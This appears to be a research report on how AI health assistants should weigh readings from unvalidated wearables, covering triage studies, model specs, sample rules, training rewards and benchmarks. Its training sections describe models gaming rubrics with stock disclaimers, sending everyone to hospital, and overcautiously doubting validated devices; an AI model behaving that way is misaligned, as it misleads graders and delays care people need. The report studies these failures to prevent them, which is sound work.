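If the user with 190/125 also has chest pain, shortness of breath, weakness or vision changes, they should call emergency services at once. These symptoms may mean the pressure is damaging the heart, brain or another organ. The American Academy of Family Physicians notes that such damage can occur at lower pressures too, so the symptoms could still be dangerous if the watch showed 150/95.

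The limits are lower in pregnancy. PCNA's *putting updated blood pressure guidelines into practice*, from a US association of cardiovascular nurses, says a pregnant patient should call their provider immediately at 160 systolic or 110 diastolic, even without symptoms. A reading of 168/104 exceeds the systolic limit. The watch may well be wrong, but a phone call takes little effort and the provider can arrange a proper measurement. The same guidance advises calling 911 at any blood pressure for severe headache, vision changes, abdominal pain, chest pain, significant swelling or shortness of breath.

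### A normal oxygen reading in a breathless person with dark skin

Suppose a user with dark skin has a fever and is breathless while sitting still, but their ring shows 96% oxygen. Because optical sensors can read too high on dark skin, the true value could be several points lower.

Suppose also that 15% of people with these symptoms need emergency care. If the ring gives a normal reading for 60% of them and 95% of the others, a normal reading lowers the probability that someone needs emergency care only from 15% to about 10%, which is still five times the 2% threshold.

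An accurate oximeter wouldn't rule out an emergency either. A blood clot in the lung or a severe asthma attack can cause breathlessness while oxygen levels are still close to normal. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case in which a man with asthma had an oxygen level of 93% to 94% after using his inhaler four times without relief. The doctors who set the correct answers classed this as an emergency.

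The user is breathless at rest, so the assistant should tell them to call emergency services and explain that the ring's reading doesn't make the breathlessness safe to ignore. Mild new breathlessness on the stairs would usually call for same-day care. This advice is inferred from the threshold, since the FDA draft on oximeters addresses manufacturers' testing and labelling. The assistant doesn't need to ask about skin colour first, because no one should dismiss these symptoms because of a normal reading.

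### Levels of response

| Response | Examples | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Chest pain, breathlessness at rest, confusion or weakness on one side, whatever the device shows | A clinician's assessment. A normal reading at home is not enough. |
| Same-day care | A pregnant user with 168/104 and no symptoms; a cuff reading above 180/120 in someone who feels well; mild new breathlessness | Warning symptoms, or symptoms that are getting worse, make it an emergency. |
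| Confirmatory measurement within days | A watch reading of 168/104 without symptoms; an irregular-rhythm alert in someone who feels well, who needs an ECG | A very high cuff reading or new symptoms make it more urgent. Normal readings from a validated device make it less so. |
| Routine visit | A cuff average slightly above the normal range; a slow rise in resting heart rate | Readings that keep climbing, or any new symptoms, bring the visit forward. |

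A watch reading above 180/120 in someone who feels well is between two of these levels. The user should get a confirmatory measurement the same day.

The assistant should ask whether symptoms are getting worse, because a single reading can't show the course of an illness. It should also be wary of secondhand reassurance. Ramaswamy and colleagues added a comment from the patient's friends or family to some cases, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. When doctors accepted either of two adjacent levels of urgency for a case, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% of those without one. Some shifts were towards more urgent care, but a friend's opinion is weak evidence in either direction.

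### When to repeat a measurement

Repeating a measurement is safe when the user has no warning symptoms and the result could change the advice. A user who feels well and sees a blood pressure of 190/125 can take ten minutes to rest and measure again. If a ring shows 84% oxygen in someone who feels normal and has cold hands, they can warm their hands, tighten the fit and try again. They should seek same-day care if the reading stays low and they can't check it with a medical oximeter.

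Repeating a measurement wastes time when the result wouldn't change the advice. A user with crushing chest pain needs to call an ambulance whether the second reading is 190/125 or 120/80. After calling, they can measure again while they wait if it doesn't distract them.

Frightened users may also keep measuring until they see a number they like. If the random error has a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the lowest of five readings will on average be about 14 mmHg below their mean, so a user whose watch averages 185 could easily get a reassuring 171. The assistant should therefore say in advance how many readings to take.

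Some checks are useful even in a possible emergency, provided the assistant also says what to do if the user can't do them. Models in a later triage experiment told a patient with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to check their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or if they couldn't check. Without that second condition, a patient with no test strips might wait at home.

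### The independent test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues, mostly based at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. At the time, it ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched on. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One gave symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

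The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, the comments from friends or family, and obstacles to care such as insurance. This gave 16 versions of each of the 60 cases, and 960 responses in total. ChatGPT had to choose one of four levels of urgency, and three doctors had set the correct answers. In half of the cases, the doctors accepted only one level.

| Correct level | Cases (responses) | Correct | Main error |
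|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 (128) | 35.2% | Too urgent in 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 (128) | 93.0% | Few errors |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 (160) | 76.9% | Errors in 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 (64) | 48.4% | Not urgent enough in 51.6% |

The headline figure of 51.6% comes from only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses in which ChatGPT underestimated the urgency. It made no such errors in the other 128 responses, which covered stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), so the error rate across all 192 responses was 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT missed emergencies among real users.

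In one response about asthma, ChatGPT identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and didn't recommend emergency care.

Adding objective findings reduced the share of ChatGPT's responses that were too urgent from 95.3% to 34.4% for people who could stay at home. For emergencies, the share that were not urgent enough rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The test didn't include doubtful readings, but if normal findings can make an assistant's advice this much less urgent, a falsely normal reading from a consumer device may do the same.

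### Replies to the test

According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI said the study didn't reflect typical use, because ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The company also said it was still improving safety before a wider release. The study predates the July redesign, so its results don't describe the current service.

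*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests part of OpenAI's objection. The researchers gave the basic versions of the same cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, 17% of responses to the original prompt gave advice that was not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models reply freely, the figure was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

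Every free-form reply counted as an error still fell into the category of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many told the patient to get care that day and go to hospital if certain signs appeared. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies disagreed that the asthma case clearly required an emergency department, so the dispute is partly about the correct answer. But the models usually recommended less than emergency care for the symptoms-only asthma case in every format. If the original doctors were right, newer models also make this error.

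ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. Yamin and colleagues attribute this result mainly to how the model implicitly weighted missed emergencies against needless referrals. When given no weights, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

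This supports stating the weights explicitly, but doesn't show that the weights were the whole problem. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed. The researchers also couldn't test the original service or see its instructions.

### The Oxford-led trial of people using chatbots

A model's advice helps only if the user gives the model the right facts and follows the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

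The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home (mostly web search), and collected 600 answers from each group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% on average | 56.3% on average |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

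Participants who used a chatbot were no better at choosing the level of care than those without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

The researchers examined 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them the first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

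These models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that real users will necessarily benefit as much. The participants also weren't ill, so they lacked a real patient's fear and firsthand knowledge of the symptoms.

The trial is relevant to both sides of the argument about ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite it as evidence that real users would do worse than tidy written cases suggest. OpenAI objects that a chatbot can ask for missing information. It can, but the 11 newer models tested in *CARE-Bench* did so in only 33.5% of the cases that required it, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. This low rate is another reason for an assistant to list the emergency symptoms in its first reply.

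### The costs of both errors

Reducing missed urgent cases often increases unnecessary recommendations of professional care, and vice versa. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro received the same brief instruction. GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of cases where it should have suggested self-care or asked a question. Gemini Pro did so in 14.6% of those cases, but missed 37.3% of the urgent ones. The test included only 51 urgent cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

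False reassurance can stop people from getting care they need. The best available figure is a West Health-Gallup estimate, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that 14 million people skipped a medical visit after AI advice. But the survey doesn't show how many of them needed the visit, and some may have been right to skip it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the assistant responds. At the specificity Apple reported for its hypertension alert, about 77 in every 1,000 people without hypertension would get a false alert over 30 days. If an assistant suggests a week of cuff readings, most of them lose a little time. If it sends them to an emergency department, they may face tests, bills and hours of worry.

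Evidence on anxiety comes mostly from related areas. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* cites research showing that online searches can worsen health anxiety by highlighting severe or unlikely conditions. Boxall, whose wearable data prompted him to see a doctor, wondered afterwards whether constant tracking had made him too aware of small changes. His account can't show how common this is or how often such worry leads to needless care.

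Researchers also know little about what people do after a chatbot advises them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that experiments on whether people follow such advice relied largely on what participants said they would do. Until studies record whether users go to the clinic or stay at home, any choice of B and C will be partly a guess.

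## Writing the rules and training a model to follow them

Companies that make AI assistants publish rules for how their models should behave. None of these rules appears to cover readings from untested devices, so an assistant that receives the 168/104 reading has to apply general rules about honesty, uncertainty and health advice.

### What the published rules imply

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to, so ChatGPT may not follow every rule in it.

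*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists the rules in the February 2025 edition of the spec. Under these rules, the model should provide information without giving regulated advice, such as medical advice. It should also express uncertainty, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. An assistant following them would explain what a reading of 168/104 means without diagnosing hypertension. The rules don't specify whether it should assume the reading is accurate.

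The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers unclear messages in more detail. If the model can't tell what the user wants, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where possible. If the user may have mistyped or misremembered something, it should ask before taking any action that could have serious consequences. But the user with the 168/104 reading copied the number correctly, so any error came from the watch.

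A later update, in August 2026, comes closer to this problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "My blood pressure is 168/104" is an unsupported premise if the only evidence is an untested watch. A model can recognise this only if it knows or suspects that the watch is untested, and the notes mention no duty to check.

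OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. Care includes following relevant professional norms. Doctors normally confirm a high blood pressure reading with a good cuff before diagnosing anything, so this value supports an assistant recommending the same step. A model could also reasonably interpret this value as a reason to send every question to a doctor.

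In the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, which implies that Claude should not sound surer of a reading than the evidence allows. Like OpenAI's Spec, the constitution does not explain how a model should learn what the evidence shows about a particular watch.

Google's framework, *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025), sets out five principles for judging a health assistant: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. The researchers applied these to an experimental Fitbit feature that answered questions about users' sleep, activity and heart data, in a staged release to more than 13,000 people.

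The framework's accuracy criteria cover misunderstood questions, wrong calculations, invented information and disagreement with scientific consensus, but not sensor error. A reply that correctly averaged a month of readings from a biased watch would pass the calculation check. A clinically trained reviewer who thought of the sensor problem could still fault the reply under consensus, since the heart associations advise against basing clinical decisions on cuffless readings.

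When the expanded Fitbit system lacked the right type of data or enough of it, it explained why it couldn't answer and suggested questions it could answer. An assistant could do the same when the data exist but are too unreliable for the question.

### A sample specification

The seven rules below turn the advice from earlier sections into instructions that a developer could write down and test.

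| Rule | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for danger first. | Symptoms, whether they are getting worse, pregnancy | Emergency or same-day care where these call for it. A normal reading never makes the advice less urgent. |
| 2. Identify the measurement. | Measure, device model, software version, time, how the user took it | A category: validated, tested with known errors, no known test, or no usable information |
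| 3. Fit the doubt to the device. | The category from rule 2, earlier readings | A specific statement of how far off the reading could be, if that affects the advice |
| 4. Fit the reliance to the decision. | What the user plans to do | Safe changes of habit can go ahead. A diagnosis or change of medicine waits for a confirmatory measurement and a clinician. |
| 5. Give a next step and a deadline. | The reading, the doubt about it, the user's risk | The least burdensome step that would settle the question in time |
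| 6. Explain only what the data support. | The record and what the user has reported | No cause without evidence for it, and a mention of any gap that matters |
| 7. Change the answer for evidence. | The user's later messages | A new answer if the user adds facts about the reading, and the same answer if they only insist |

The 168/104 message is an easy case for these rules. For a harder one, suppose a 70-year-old man started a stronger blood pressure tablet last week. This morning his watch shows 96/58, and he feels lightheaded when he stands up. His doctor told him to skip the tablet if his systolic pressure falls below 100. He asks whether to skip the dose that is due now. His linked data lists the source only as "watch".

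Under rule 1, there is no sign of an emergency, because he hasn't fainted and has no chest pain or confusion, but lightheadedness on a new tablet justifies a call to the prescriber today. The assistant can't identify the watch, so under rule 2 the watch counts as having no known test. Under rule 3, the reading could be off by 20 points or more, so his systolic pressure might be 76 or 116.

Rule 4 is then bad advice. Under it, any change of medicine has to wait, so he would take the tablet as usual. The tablet could make him faint if the reading is right, whereas taking it an hour late would probably do him very little harm if the reading is wrong. The rule was written as if keeping to the usual medicine were the cautious choice, but when a dose is due, taking it is also a risk.

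The rule also needs to say that if a dose is due and either taking or skipping it could cause harm, the user should get a better measurement or speak to the prescriber or a pharmacist before deciding. The assistant would then tell the man to sit down and measure with a validated upper-arm cuff. If the cuff also reads below 100, he should follow his doctor's plan. If he has no cuff, he should call the prescriber or a pharmacist before taking the tablet. Whatever the cuff shows, he should report the lightheadedness that day, and call emergency services if he faints, has chest pain or becomes confused.

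### Fixed rules or reasons

A model that had learned only the original rule 4 would have told the man to take his tablet. It might have avoided this mistake if it had also learned the reason for the rule, which is that an untested reading is too weak to justify a risk that a better measurement could remove. That reason applies equally to taking the tablet and to skipping it.

Anthropic's constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It warns that a model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even where that doesn't help, might learn to protect itself instead of serving the user. Training a model to say "see your doctor" after every watch reading could have the same effect.

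OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

Fixed rules also have advantages. Developers can predict what a model will do under them, graders can quickly check whether it followed them, and a determined user has less room to argue. A model that judges each case individually may give in to a user who insists that his expensive watch must be right.

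Examples can teach a model how to apply reasons, but only if the cases are difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show what to do in hard cases. A reading of 168/104 with crushing chest pain would be such an example, because every consideration favors calling an ambulance. The tablet case is more instructive because its two risks conflict.

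Rule 1 should stay fixed, because exceptions are rare and a mistake can kill. The ban on changing medicine based only on a reading from an unvalidated device should also be fixed, with the added sentence about doses that are due. The other rules depend more on circumstances, so a developer should teach them by explaining the reasons for them and giving difficult examples.

### Giving the model the device details

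A model can't follow rule 2 if the software around it removes the name of the device. AskWearables, the intermediary program that Kodathala and colleagues built, stores every value with its source, method and device, and keeps the local time. Its summaries also show any change of device. For one invented person, the summary gave a weekly step total and showed that three of the seven days had no data.

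The fields that Kodathala and colleagues describe don't include validation status. In their experiment, the tool description also included a statement that code had computed the numbers and an instruction to "rely on them". This is good advice about the arithmetic, but a model could take it as a reason to trust the sensor. A developer could narrow the instruction, for example by saying that the calculations are reliable but the measurements may not be.

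A summary of the 168/104 reading that supported the sample rules might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Blood pressure, 168/104, the highest of 12 readings today |
| Device | Brand, exact model and software version |
| Method | Optical, no cuff; last calibrated 19 days ago |
| Time and conditions | 14:10 local time, four minutes after a walk ended |
| Evidence | No entry for this model and measure on validatebp.org or STRIDE BP; checked 1 December 2026 |

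Code can fill in most of these fields before the model sees the question. It should also calculate any averages and trends, because the full record is too long for a model to handle well. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) note in *SensorLM* that a single day of minute-by-minute data from several sensors would take more than 200,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

AskWearables splits this work between a model and fixed code. The model sees the user's question and a list of available measures, but not the data. It translates the question into a structured query, such as total steps between two dates, and tested code runs it. The code reports a trend only if the trend stands out clearly from the noise, and it excludes days with too little data from the user's baseline.

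Fixed code can answer only the questions its designers planned for. On a public set of questions about wearable data, AskWearables refused 84% of those it couldn't support, while models given the whole record refused 48%. But it correctly answered only 50% of the answerable questions, compared with 56% for the models given the whole record. A revised version matched those models at 55% on new questions. The Fitbit system that Winslow and colleagues describe is more flexible because its model can write new code for complex questions, though that code may contain new mistakes.

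AskWearables also protects privacy by releasing as little data as possible, which can conflict with safety. At one setting, it releases to the model only the fact that a value is above the user's usual range, which wouldn't show whether a pregnant user had passed the limit of 160 systolic. The program also refuses questions about sensitive categories such as glucose and heart-rhythm notifications, and an assistant must not mistake a refusal for a normal result.

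### Looking up the evidence, and what can break

The simplest way to check whether a device is validated is to have code search the registers. The code should match both the device model and the measurement, and report a missing entry differently from a failed search.

| Result of the search | What the assistant can tell the user |
|---|---|
| Listed for this measure | The model passed a recognised test, which may not cover people like the user. |
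| Not listed | The assistant found no accepted test. This doesn't mean that the device is inaccurate. |
| Device not identified | The model name would help. Until then, the reading could be far off. |
| List unavailable, or older than the device | The assistant can't tell whether anyone has validated the device. |

A medical search engine could find studies that the registers don't include. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI gave developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The model would still have to check whether a study tested the user's watch, and whether it covered blood pressure or only heart rate.

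When the device is unknown, the main danger is that the software or the model guesses what it is. If a user writes "my watch", a model may assume a popular brand and use its error figures. A loose search could also confuse similar names, returning the study of the original Huawei Watch D for the Watch D2, and the assistant would then quote errors from a different product. Writing "unknown" in the summary is safer than naming a probable match.

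An out-of-date list may omit a watch that passed a test last month, so the assistant recommends a cuff check that the user may not have needed. It may also still show a pass for a watch whose maker has since changed the algorithm, so the assistant relies on untested readings. The second mistake is more dangerous because it removes the reason to check. A stored pass should therefore expire as soon as the software version changes, and every search result should show its date.

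### Training on written answers

No published work appears to have trained a model to weigh a reading according to the evidence about the device. Developers could instead put the rules in the model's instructions, but that may not be enough. In Zhu and colleagues' test, telling models to stay within the evidence helped some far more than others. Training with methods from related work might make the behaviour more dependable.

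Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show a model many inputs with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely. Google fine-tuned PH-LLM, a version of Gemini for sleep and fitness coaching, on case studies written by experts. For doubtful readings, clinicians would receive a user's message, details of the device and evidence about its accuracy, and write the reply they would want the user to get.

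Expert answers are expensive, so developers often generate training text automatically. This can teach a model to treat sensor readings as accurate. SensorLM was trained on descriptions that software produced from 59.7 million hours of wearable data. The descriptions reported averages, trends and events, such as an outdoor bike ride between two times, as facts. That suits a model meant to recognise activities, but if a watch misread the wearer's heart rate, the description repeated the error.

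### An example from sleep advice

In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Chicago, found a way to generate answers that stay closer to published evidence. They used Fitbit records from 1,500 adults, each with 14 to 60 days of sleep and activity data.

They first wrote 22 evidence cards based on 46 sources, including clinical guidelines, research papers and device documentation. Each card gives a fact or recommendation, when it applies, and the claims it must not support. One card gives a reference value of at least seven hours of sleep for adults aged 18 to 64. It applies only if the person repeatedly sleeps clearly less than that, so a model may not use it to interpret a single short night.

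A large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then produced advice for each person in several roles:

1. It ran code to summarise the record.
2. It described the main sleep pattern and chose the relevant cards.
3. It wrote advice based on the summary and those cards.
4. Fixed checks compared the numbers in the advice with the record and the cards.
5. The model, without seeing which cards it had chosen, worked out which ones the advice required. If the two sets didn't match, it revised the example, for up to five rounds.

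Tan and colleagues used 1,200 of the resulting examples to train much smaller models, with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training a small model to reproduce a large one's behaviour is called **distillation**. The small models learned the intermediate steps as well as the final advice. In use, a small model describes the sleep pattern and names the cards it needs, and software inserts the exact text of those cards before the model writes its advice. The model therefore can't recall the evidence incorrectly, though it can still choose the wrong card.

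The researchers measured how well each model's advice for the remaining 300 people matched the expected cards. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the advice misses a relevant card or relies on an irrelevant one.

| Model | Match with the expected evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all 22 cards | 0.288 |
| GPT Health, given all 22 cards | 0.423 |
| 0.8-billion model trained on final advice only | 0.536 |
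| The same, also given all 22 cards | 0.556 |
| 0.8-billion model trained on all the steps | 0.613 |
| The same, choosing the best of 16 descriptions of the sleep pattern | 0.680 |

Access to the cards alone made little difference, but learning to choose the right card before writing helped more. This suggests that a model responding to doubtful readings should also learn to identify the device and its evidence as a separate step.

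The comparison with the larger commercial models is less convincing because the expected cards came from the same process that produced the small model's training examples. The small model had learned which cards that process tends to choose, while another model could have made a different but reasonable choice. Human ratings avoid some of this problem. In 30 cases, physicians and medical students rated the small model 4.47 out of 5 for overall quality and GPT Health 3.80.

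The raters also scored whether the advice matched the record and gave the small model 4.98. But nobody compared the Fitbit records with a laboratory sleep recording, so advice based on a night of faulty data could still get a perfect score.

The card format would suit evidence about devices. A card for the KC08 could give the watch's limits of agreement with a cuff. The card would apply to that model in seated adults, and it would forbid using a normal reading to rule out high blood pressure or making any claim about other watches.

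### Paired examples that change only the device

A model can learn from written answers to sound cautious without learning when caution is right. Paired examples address this by using user messages that differ only in the device.

In one example, the 168/104 reading comes from an untested optical watch, and the right reply recommends checking it with a validated cuff before drawing conclusions. In the other, it comes from a validated upper-arm cuff that the user has used correctly for a week. The right reply then treats the blood pressure as high and recommends seeing a doctor, without suggesting another monitor.

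Developers can use such pairs in **preference training**, which shows a model two replies to the same message and adjusts it towards the better one. The cautious reply is better when the device is the watch but worse when it is the cuff. No stock reply is better in both cases, so the model's choice of reply has to depend on the device.

Other pairs should have the same answer in both examples. If the user has crushing chest pain, the model should tell them to get emergency care whichever device they used. Without such pairs, the model might learn that a better device always changes the advice.

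If every trustworthy device in the training examples came from a famous company, the model might also learn to judge devices by brand and ignore the evidence. Developers can prevent this by inventing device names, supplying the evidence in the record, and swapping the evidence between names from one pair to the next.

### Rewards from rubrics

In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes several replies to a message, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For open-ended advice, the grader usually uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The grader is often another language model, because training requires far more scores than people could provide.

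Winslow and colleagues recommend yes-or-no criteria, which graders apply more consistently than rating scales. They also warn that superficial features, such as reply length, can bias a grading model. The wording of each criterion matters more in training than in testing, because training will steer the model toward whatever kind of reply scores best.

Suppose a rubric gives one point each for mentioning that wearables can be inaccurate, avoiding a diagnosis and recommending professional care. A model could earn all three points with a reply like this:

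> Wearable readings can be inaccurate, and I can't diagnose you. Please speak to a healthcare professional about any concerns.

This reply would get full marks as an answer to the 168/104 message, to a report of a normal resting heart rate of 62, or to a user with crushing chest pain. It would be useless in the first two cases and dangerous in the third. Stricter criteria would prevent it from getting full marks.

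| Loose criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|
| Mentions that wearables can be inaccurate | Explains how the evidence about this device affects this reading; loses a point for doubting a reading that the evidence supports |
| Avoids a diagnosis | Does not treat an uncertain reading as established, but explains what it would mean if true |
| Recommends professional care | Gives the right level of care and a deadline; loses points for advice that is too urgent or not urgent enough |

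### Rewards for honest probabilities

A rubric can reward a reply for sounding uncertain, but it can't show whether the amount of uncertainty is right. Developers can train a model to express the right amount by asking it for a probability and comparing that with what happened. For the 168/104 reading, they could ask how likely it is that a week of validated cuff readings will average at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. The outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

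The **Brier score** for a single prediction is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 70% of users with this reading, this watch and this history turn out to have high blood pressure:

| Stated probability | Score if high (70% of users) | Score if not high (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
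| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model gets the best average by stating 0.7, the true probability. This holds in general. If the true probability is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the model does worse if it exaggerates or understates its confidence.

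A similar scoring rule can have the opposite effect and reward false certainty. If developers used the absolute difference between p and the outcome as the penalty, then for an event that happens 70% of the time, a model that stated 0.7 would average a penalty of 0.42, while one that stated 1.0 would average only 0.30.

The Brier score also rewards a model for using information about the device. Suppose half of the readings come from validated cuffs, and 90% of the cuff users have high blood pressure. The other half come from untested watches, and 50% of the watch users have high blood pressure. A model that always outputs a probability of 0.7 is right on average, because 70% of all the users have high blood pressure, and its average score is 0.21. A model that outputs 0.9 for the cuffs and 0.5 for the watches gets a better average score of 0.17.

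This reward is much weaker for rare dangers. If 2% of users with some complaint need emergency care, a model that states 0 instead of 0.02 worsens its expected score by only 0.0004. Yet even a 2% chance can justify sending someone to care. A logarithmic score suits such cases better, because it gives an infinite penalty if the model states 0 and the event happens. A fixed rule about warning symptoms is still needed, because a model can state a good probability and then give bad advice.

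Suitable outcome data are also hard to collect. Developers need consumer readings followed by proper measurements, and people who complete both steps may not be typical. In the Apple study of irregular-rhythm alerts, most people who received an alert never returned a usable ECG patch. A model trained on data from those who did would learn how often the patch confirmed their alerts, but that rate may differ for everyone else.

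### How training can go wrong

Even a stricter rubric can produce stock disclaimers. If the grader looks for a specific error figure, the model may learn to write "this could be off by 20 points" about every device. That is reasonable for a blood pressure reading from a cuffless watch but wrong for a resting heart rate. The grader should receive the evidence on each device's accuracy and check the figure against it.

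Blanket referral results from penalizing only missed emergencies. Suppose 5 of 100 users need emergency care and the reward subtracts 50 points for each one the model misses. A model that sends all 100 users to hospital loses nothing. If the reward also subtracts 1 point for each needless trip, that model loses 95 points, while a model that sends the 5 emergencies and 10 other users loses only 10. The second penalty applies only if the training examples include people who can safely stay at home.

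A model that doubts readings regardless of the device is harder to notice than one that trusts them too easily, because doubtful replies look responsible. A developer who has just corrected a model for trusting readings from watches may be pleased to see it question every reading. But if it also questions a week of careful readings from a validated cuff, it gives someone with high blood pressure a reason to delay treatment. Training should therefore include as many examples of the model wrongly doubting a good device as of it wrongly trusting a bad one.

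## Testing the behaviour against clinical evidence

After writing rules and training a model on them, a developer needs to know whether the model weighs a reading according to the evidence about the device. Existing tests of health assistants can't show this because they seldom include a reading that the assistant should doubt.

### What existing tests cover

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) gives the fullest count. It sorts 27,801 questions from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) involving people's own health data by the ability each question tests. Of these, 99.5% tested data analysis, such as averaging a month of steps or comparing two weeks of sleep, and 0.2%, or roughly 55 questions, were about the quality of the data.

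Those few questions mostly asked the model to find missing or incorrect values, such as glucose readings that were probably wrong. Usually, no later question tested whether the model took the flaw into account. A model could correctly report that a sensor failed on Tuesday, still include Tuesday's readings in the weekly average, and lose no marks.

The 0.2% is approximate because a language model did much of the sorting. The model was about 90% accurate on the questions the researchers checked, and that error rate could easily distort the count of such a small category. Even if the true share were ten times as high, it would be only 2%.

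The benchmarks also treat each record as meaning the same thing from beginning to end. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar argue that a test should include a change in how the data were produced, to see whether the model notices and asks the user about it. None of the eight benchmarks includes such a change, so none would catch the mistake ChatGPT made when Geoffrey Fowler changed watches. WearableQA would also miss it, because Lee and colleagues' answer key treats the recorded readings as correct.

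A second analysis, by researchers at Apple, found similar gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks. Wearable data appeared in 17.7% of them, but mostly as low-stakes measures such as step counts and sleep logs. Only 139 questions (0.7%) concerned hypertension, and 4.6% mentioned someone over 65. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide no evidence either way about how well models handle the missing topics.

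### How HealthBench and RubricsTree grade answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model wrote most of them, based on situations that physicians listed. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation. A grading model checks the assistant's reply against each criterion in the rubric, adding points for desirable features and subtracting them for undesirable ones. One subset of 3,671 conversations uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated. These criteria cover critical behaviours such as emergency referral.

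Each HealthBench conversation has its own rubric, so a physician could give a model points for asking whether a monitor is validated. But Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found few conversations about self-tracked data, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model treats readings from an unvalidated watch. HealthBench Professional is even less relevant because its 525 cases are clinicians' queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

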